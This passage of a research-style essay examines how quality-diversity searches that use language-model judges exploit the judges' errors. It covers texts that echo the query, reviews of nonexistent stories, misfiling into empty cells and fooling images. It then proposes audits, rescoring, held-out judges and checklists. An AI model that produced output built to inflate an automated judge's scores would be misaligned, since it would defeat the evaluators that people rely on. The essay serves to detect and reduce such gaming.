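They are more definite about the searches that used embeddings instead of a prompted judge, and the published texts support them. A text's quality score was its similarity to a reference phrase, as in the early search for *Die Hard* reviews. Here the phrase was the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", so a text that simply repeated the query would get the highest score.

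Two search runs, one with seeds and one without, kept the text "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods," with scores of 0.923 and 0.929. The highest score, 0.937, went to "You are an opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." The generator could easily produce these texts because the heading of its prompt contains nearly the same words.

Two readers rated 20 texts from four such runs. Seven of the texts had a quality score above 0.9, and both readers gave all seven the lowest rating. The other 13 had an average rating of 2.3. So among these texts, a very high score was a sign of a bad text.

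The prompted judge led to better-rated texts in all four matched pairs of runs, but this doesn't rule out exploitation. The reviews of imaginary stories, like "Random opinion piece", replace the requested text with a description of it.

In the more recent *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only source of selection in a search for programs, charts and written answers. The share of answers that met every constraint in a set of hard instructions rose from 72% to 95%. They warn that such a search could evolve solutions that merely cater to the judge's biases, including a known preference for longer outputs, but they do not measure this risk.

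But on Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks for reasoning and for charts, the judge also supplied the final score, so higher scores could come from better work or from text that better exploited the judge. The searches were also short, with four candidates and three rounds, which gave exploitation little time to build up. Unlike in QDAIF, Zhao and colleagues pass the judge's written criticism to the generator, which can use it directly both to repair real faults and to learn what the judge looks for.

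### Getting into a cell that has no rivals

A text can exploit the judge either by getting an inflated quality score or by being put in a cell where it doesn't belong. If that cell is empty, the text enters the archive regardless of its quality.

Suppose the generator can't write anything that belongs in a certain cell, but the judge mistakenly assigns one text in 1,000 to it. Over 2,000 rounds, the chance that the cell gets filled anyway is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. If the judge makes this mistake with one text in 200, the chance is above 99.9%, and the cell receives about ten such texts, of which the archive keeps the highest-scoring one. Errors too rare to matter in a test of the judge's accuracy are therefore enough to produce nearly full coverage.

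Misfiling also pays well in QD score, because a text in a previously empty cell adds its whole score to the total.

A text with no competition can hold a cell despite a very low quality score, as is easy to see at the ends of the axes. When the judge sorted the stories from the shuffled prompt by ending, the happiest cell held a story about a struggling author who sells a novel. The story has no spy or politician, and its quality score was 0.047. The judge was right about the ending, and the story kept its place because no better one had reached that cell. A text that the judge puts in the wrong cell can survive for the same reason.

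One text seems to have used both routes. It begins "A great story. The characters were believable" and occupied the most romantic cell in the unseeded search by genre, with a quality score of 0.977. It mentions no romance. Both readers labelled it neutral and gave it a 1.

The two routes need different checks. Asking readers how good the texts are would catch the reviews of imaginary stories, but not a good thriller in the romance column. For example, both readers gave a respectable 3 to the story in which a politician and a spy investigate each other, although neither saw any romance in it. A misfiled text can also become a parent, and children that resemble it will often get the same wrong label. A search can therefore improve a misfiled text for hundreds of rounds without producing one that belongs in the cell.

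### The precedent with images

MAP-Elites produced a well-known case of exploitation years before anyone used a language model as a judge. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used it to evolve pictures for an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The archive had one cell per category, and a picture's score in each cell was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that category. Each new picture competed in all 1,000 cells.

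The researchers tried two ways of generating pictures. The first changed pixels independently. After 20,000 generations, the judge's median confidence was only about 22%, though 45 categories held pictures with at least 99% confidence, and most of these looked like static. The second used small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position and so tend to draw regular patterns. After only 5,000 generations, the median was 88%, similar to the judge's confidence in real photographs, yet people who didn't know the category could not recognise the objects. How far a search can exploit a judge therefore depends heavily on what the generator can easily produce.

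The picture for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only had to produce features that distinguish a category, not a whole object. The equivalent in text would be a story with a few words typical of horror but no frightening events.

Many of the pictures repeat one element. The researchers removed some of the copies and ran the classifier on the pictures again, a test that is missing for the opinions about vegetables. In many cases the classifier's confidence fell slightly, so the repetition had accounted for part of the score.

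On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures with the same kind of pattern-drawing network as the generator by choosing the ones they liked. Those pictures are often recognisable, and the classifier's first guess often relates to the name the breeder chose. The generator could therefore draw recognisable things, but it stopped doing so when the classifier chose the pictures instead of people.

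Two further results suggest that the problem is hard to fix. Some pictures also fooled a second network with a different design, although others worked only on the network used to evolve them. And when the researchers retrained a network that recognises handwritten digits to reject the fooling pictures, further searches still found pictures that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

The comparison with texts has limits. The image classifier was trained only on photographs and could not label a picture as showing nothing, whereas a language model judges text much closer to its training data. The few-shot generator also starts from readable examples, which keeps most of its output readable. The image search rewarded every increase in the classifier's confidence in a label, but in QDAIF a story already in the most romantic cell gains nothing from being rated more romantic.

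However, the search had trouble with cats and dogs, which have many closely related categories in the data. One explanation Nguyen and colleagues consider is that a picture of one breed has to score higher for that breed than for all the similar ones to get high confidence. If that is right, a judge choosing only between "horror" and "romance" is about as easy to fool as possible, because a story has to score higher for one genre than for just one alternative.

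The same three researchers also saw promise in this kind of search. The subtitle of their paper *Innovation Engines* (2015) begins "Automated Creativity", and Bradley and colleagues cite the paper as a forerunner of their own work. The two views are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues were struck by how diverse the fooling pictures were, and an orange pattern on blue may be worth looking at even if it is a poor picture of a starfish. Whether the search has failed depends on what people wanted from it. For a writing archive, the people to ask are readers, and they gave the reviews of imaginary stories the lowest possible rating.

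### Many cells or one best text

A grid could either worsen or reduce exploitation of the judge compared with a search for a single best text, because it has effects in both directions.

Dividing candidates among the cells of a grid reduces how much the judge overrates each winner. If 2,000 candidates compete for one place, and quality and judging error vary equally, the winner's score contains an average error of about 2.4 standard deviations. If the same candidates are spread evenly over 20 cells, 100 compete in each, and the average error in each winner's score falls to 1.77. However, the QD score adds up the scores of all 20 winners, so its total error is larger than that of the single winner.

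The axis can also force texts away from an exploit. In the embedding searches, the texts closest to the query were neutral in sentiment and collected in the middle of the grid. To reach the ends, a text had to express an opinion, which lowered its similarity to the query and made it better to read. Over the four runs, texts from the middle cell had an average rating of 1.0, and those from the most positive cell averaged 2.75. In every run, the printed text with the highest score had the lowest possible rating. A search for only the highest-scoring text would have favored texts like these, while the grid also kept better ones.

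The prompted judge's top score was also a poor guide to quality. Readers rated five texts in each of the twelve sets from seeded and unseeded QDAIF searches. The text the judge scored highest in each set received an average reader rating of 3.0, while the sets as a whole averaged 3.2, so keeping only the top-scoring text would have been no better than picking one of the five at random. The comparison isn't perfect, because some cells are harder to write for than others.

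This protection fails when an exploit works equally well with every label. In the search by ending that replaced one example at a time and had no seeds, all five printed stories, from the most tragic cell to the happiest, open with the title of the same le Carré novel. In the standard opinion search without seeds, all five texts contain a line such as "Here is a random opinion piece", whether they praise vegetables or condemn them. A grid also makes misfiling possible, and it lets weak texts survive, since a text that loses in a crowded cell may hold a sparse one and supply examples from there.

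Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one category at a time gave the same results as MAP-Elites, though they don't show the data. This fits the rest of the evidence, because each cell in their search rewarded its own exploit and no axis selected against it. A grid seems to help when reaching a cell requires something the exploit lacks, such as a strong opinion in the embedding searches.

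Even when an archive doesn't prevent the search from exploiting the judge, it makes the exploit easier to notice. If a search for the single best text returns a story with a famous title in front of it, the title might look like an accident. When the same title appears in five cells of an archive, anyone who opens a few of them will see the problem.

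## Ways to limit exploitation and to audit an archive

Scoring a text several times reduces the effect of chance on its score, but not the effect of a preference that the judge shows every time. Extra judges, checklists and quality thresholds can weaken that effect, unless all the judges share the preference. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on robots, software or questions with known answers, and hardly at all on fiction, so people still have to read the archive to judge whether it is good.

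### Scoring a text more than once

Robotics researchers encountered the problem of lucky scores before anyone evolved stories. A simulated robot may start from a slightly different position each time, so the same controller gets different scores, and MAP-Elites keeps the controllers that happened to do well. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) measured the effect on four robot tasks. It re-evaluated each elite 512 times and used the median results to place the elites in an empty grid, called the corrected archive. The *QD-score loss* is the share of the original QD score lost in this correction.

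Ordinary MAP-Elites had the largest loss of the methods Flageat and Cully compared. Even a version that generated its candidates at random lost less on three of the four tasks. They attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly evaluating similar solutions until one gets a lucky score. Few-shot crossover also produces many close variants of each elite, so a search for texts could have the same problem.

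The simplest remedy is to score every candidate several times, but this leaves fewer evaluations for new candidates. A search with 1,024 evaluations per generation can try only 128 candidates if it scores each one eight times. In Flageat and Cully's tests, repeated scoring was no better than ordinary MAP-Elites on two tasks. They suspect that it rejects unsteady early solutions that could have led to better ones.

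Admitting a candidate after one or two evaluations and checking it again later seems to work better. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) spend a quarter of the evaluations on elites already in the archive. A rechecked elite can lose its place or move to another cell, so each cell keeps up to eight solutions in reserve. The method matched the best alternative on every task and beat all of them on the hardest. In a second experiment, they changed an existing algorithm from trying 128 new candidates per generation to trying 96 and rechecking 32 elites. The corrected QD score rose on all three tasks, with no increase in the number of evaluations.

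For a poetry search of 200 rounds, the same split would mean 150 new poems and 50 rechecks, two for each of the 25 cells. The rechecks should cover genre and tone as well as quality. A poem on the border between "dark" and "mysterious" may get a different label each time the model judges it, which gives it two chances to land in a cell with a weak elite.

Rescoring only the texts that are about to win a cell takes even fewer ratings. In the earlier example, where every poem deserves a 7 but one in five gets an 8, a single rating per poem left an 89% chance that the cell's score was too high after ten poems. Using the median of three ratings lowers this to 67% and takes 20 extra ratings. If the program instead requests a second rating only when the first would win the cell, and keeps the lower of the two, the chance falls to 34% with about two extra ratings. However, a poem that deserves an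 8 will sometimes lose its place because its second rating is too low.

Guo and colleagues' 2026 system for evolving texts and programs keeps three evaluations per entry, compares medians and rechecks 10% of the elites in each generation. They tested the system with several other parts removed, but never without these steps, so their tests don't show how much these steps contribute.

There may also be little random error for repeated scoring to remove. Zhao and colleagues had a judge score charts repeatedly at a high temperature, which makes its answers more random. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the charts, was 0.895 for a single rating and 0.988 for the average of ten. It would probably be lower within a cell, where the candidates are more alike. But a judge that always overrates long poems would also be highly reliable, and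 averaging its scores would not correct that error.

### Adding more judges

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several models as judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots. In the earlier example, a judge adds 3 points to any text that contains a certain phrase. If only one of three judges does this, averaging their scores reduces the bonus to 1, and texts with the phrase usually lose to better ones. Averaging does not reduce the bonus if all three judges add it.

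Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent information as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. The judges in this test chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels:

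| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies. The errors of two frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight model. Mixing the two kinds therefore gives the most independent panel, but not always the most accurate one, because the small models are often wrong. The full panel was the most accurate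 on a second set of 300 pairs, where the frontier models made more errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and using only the best judge from each family lowered this to 1.9. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, but identifying that judge requires human labels.

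People make better panels in this respect. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

Neither study used stories or poems, where the correlations could be higher or lower. A search selects texts that score well with the whole panel, so it could collect texts that all the judges overrate. Adding judges makes exploitation harder when their errors differ, but high scores from every judge are weak evidence that a text is good.

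An extra judge may be more useful outside the search. A *held-out judge* scores the archive only after the search has finished, so the search cannot have favoured texts that exploit errors only that judge makes. *PREFINE* (2025), a study of stories written to suit individual readers, used a second judge in a similar way because its main judge belonged to the same model family as the generator. The two judges' win rates differed by 5.6 percentage points (90% interval 2.3 to 8.9). *PREFINE* concludes that family bias had a limited effect, which is reasonable, although the interval suggests that the choice of judge mattered somewhat.

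A held-out judge can still make errors that readers would notice. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. It chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, but readers gave those stories only 55% of their 420 votes. Part of the gap arises because a judge can pick the slightly better story every time while readers' votes are split. That doesn't explain the result for the DeepSeek models, where the judge chose the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs but readers gave those stories only 43% of their votes.

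### Checklists instead of one rating

Asking about each criterion separately targets the errors a judge makes when it weighs many criteria at once. QDAIF's judge might have caught the story that was one sentence printed twice if it had been asked only whether any sentence was repeated. A program that checks for repeated sentences would certainly have caught it.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao et al., 2025) is the most detailed test of a search guided by a checklist. One model splits the user's request into requirements that a judge can check, such as whether a chart has a title. A second model, GPT-4.1-nano in the text tasks, writes four candidates. GPT-4o then marks each requirement as met or not and suggests improvements. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets. The better half become parents, which the second model revises using the suggestions, and the cycle runs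 for up to three rounds. The method has no grid, so it searches for one good answer rather than a varied collection.

On the hard part of InfoBench, a set of instructions with several constraints each, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 72% to 95%. On the easy part, it rose from 87% to 98%. The answers did not get longer (on the hard tasks, they averaged 2,025 characters before and 1,987 after), which is evidence against the simplest form of exploitation, lengthening answers to raise their scores.

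The experiment compares a single attempt with a search that cost almost five times as much, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. If every attempt had an independent 72% chance of success, picking the best of four would succeed more than 99% of the time. In practice, attempts at the same hard task often fail together, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra attempts from that of the checklist. Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare the checklist with a single overall rating or ask people to rate the answers, and they don't say who or what scored InfoBench.

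Their software tasks test the search itself better, because the results compare the best candidate before and after the three rounds. The share of requirements met rose from 48% to 62%, but the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. So few tasks were solved that the fall may reflect a single task. Still, a program can meet more of its requirements without working, just as a story can include everything on a list and be dull.

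A judge could check most of these requirements, but it can't check most literary merit in the same way. Most readers would agree on whether the politician appears, for example, but often not on whether the ending is earned. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, people agreed with each other much more on the quality checks, such as whether a story is complete, than on genre, style and tone.

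Rating each quality separately doesn't make a lenient judge stricter, either. Tutone and colleagues had their judge rate eleven qualities one at a time, and it still gave every AI story full marks on six of them.

A checklist of five questions also allows only six possible scores, and once a story has met all five requirements, no later story can beat it. A checklist is therefore better for deciding which texts may enter the archive than for ranking the good ones. For the stories about a spy and a politician, the questions could be whether both characters appear, whether the text tells a story instead of describing one, and whether it repeats any sentence. The second question is meant to exclude the reviews of imaginary stories that QDAIF's judge scored at about 0.99.

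### A minimum standard instead of a maximum score

A threshold on the judge's score removes the reward for raising a text's score any further once it has passed. Every text above the threshold counts as good enough, and a criterion other than that score decides which of them to keep.

Bradley and colleagues added a minimum quality score of 0.8 to two methods. One was novelty search, and the other accepted a text as an example for later prompts only if its wording overlapped little with earlier texts. They chose 0.8 because readers in their human study had generally rated texts with such scores highly.

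The filter significantly improved the QD scores of the method based on wording. It helped novelty search on the grid with two story axes but not on the other grids. But the QD score rewards high scores from the judge, which a search with a threshold stops pursuing, so it was a poor test of whether the filter reduces exploitation. Readers did not rate texts from the filtered searches.

A threshold might reduce how often the overrated phrase wins. In the example where two of 100 candidates contain the phrase, one of those two takes the cell about 88% of the time if the highest score wins. If the program instead picks at random among all texts that pass a threshold, and one in ten ordinary texts passes, that falls to about 16%.

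When the judge's errors are random, however, a threshold discards useful information. In the earlier example where quality and error vary equally, the top scorer of 100 texts was 1.77 standard deviations better than the average text, but a random pick from the top tenth would be only 1.24 better. A threshold therefore makes sense when the highest scores are suspect, as in the QDAIF study, where scores above 0.995 no longer tracked readers' ratings.

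A threshold doesn't keep exploits out. The reviews of imaginary stories and the sentence printed twice would both have easily passed the 0.8 filter. A threshold works best with a checklist and a rule for choosing among the texts that pass, such as preferring the one that differs most from its neighbours.

### An audit that a reader can follow

The search should save every text it generates, with its round number, score and cell, because the final archive is not enough for an audit. A comparison set generated from a fixed prompt is also useful, because it shows what the generator writes when no judge selects its texts.

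1. Score the final archive with a held-out judge. This judge places each text on an empty grid according to its own labels and scores, as in a corrected archive. It should also score the comparison set, because it may simply be stricter.

2. Sample texts from every cell. The elites come first, since a grid of 25 poems is short enough to read in full. For each cell, add a random sample of the other texts that the judge placed there during the search, which shows how reliable its label is.

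3. Have people label and rate the texts without seeing the judge's answers or the source of any text. The comparison texts should be mixed in, and the labels should include "neither". Afterwards, readers should see the elites together and note which ones share a plot.

4. Report the QD scores from both judges and from readers side by side, for the archive and for the comparison set.

5. Compare early and late elites. A program can measure their length, count repeated sentences and find openings that occur in several cells.

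To illustrate the first step with invented numbers, suppose the search's judge gives the poems in a full 25-cell archive an average rating of 8, for a QD score of 200. The held-out judge moves five poems into cells that already hold better ones and gives the remaining 20 an average of 7. The corrected QD score is 140, a loss of 30%. If the held-out judge also rates the comparison poems one point lower than the search's judge, the drop from 8 to 7 probably reflects strictness. Strictness doesn't explain the five moves, but readers can say which judge placed those poems correctly.

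Sampling by cell matters because a judge can be accurate on average but unreliable on particular texts. Guo and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.84 between their GPT-4 judge and 300 human annotations. However, the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that language models' ratings agree well with people's when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories, which are what an archive contains.

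The readers who label outputs to test the judge should resemble the people the archive is for, and the labels may also require some expertise. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with training in creative writing agreed fairly well on which passage better matched an author's style (kappa of 0.58), while general readers agreed much less (kappa of 0.10). General readers' labels might therefore be too inconsistent to test the judge on an axis for literary style.

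The human QD score from the QDAIF study is a reasonable model for the fourth step, but the report should give each reader's score separately. For one set of five stories, the two readers' scores differed by 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The judge and the readers also use different scales, so their totals can't be compared directly. It is more informative to check whether the judge and the readers both score the search higher than the fixed prompt. If only the judge does, the search may have exploited the judge.

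A trend in the fifth step justifies a closer look but doesn't prove exploitation. Later poems may be longer because they are more developed, and a ballad may repeat a line on purpose. One can delete the suspicious feature and have the search's judge score the text again, as researchers did with repeated elements in the evolved pictures. If a story loses much of its score when a famous title is deleted from the top, the title was probably inflating the score.

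### How many labels are enough

Suppose that readers label 20 texts from one cell and agree with the judge on 16. The observed agreement is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion *p* from *n* labels, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 out of 20, it runs from 58% to 92%, so the judge might be wrong about two texts in five or fewer than one in ten.

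| Matches | Labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 500 | 76% to 83% |

Twenty labels per cell are still enough to reveal the worst cells. In the earlier example of a rare cell, only 15% of the texts filed there belonged in it. A sample of 20 from such a cell might contain 3 matches, which gives an interval from 5% to 36%, well below 80%.

On the poetry grid, 20 labels in each of the 25 cells make 500, with 100 for each genre and 100 for each tone. That is enough to show whether the judge has particular trouble with a genre such as limericks. These intervals assume independent labels, so the 20 labels in a cell should come from 20 different poems. Two readers' labels for the same ten poems provide less information, as do labels for 20 near-copies of one poem.

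With 25 cells, some can look bad by chance. If the judge's true agreement with readers were 80% in every cell, there would be a 56% chance that at least one cell had 12 or fewer matches out of 20. An auditor should therefore draw a second sample from a cell before dropping it or rewriting its label. If the held-out judge's scores lead to changes in the search, the next audit needs a different judge, because the search has been adjusted to suit the previous judge.
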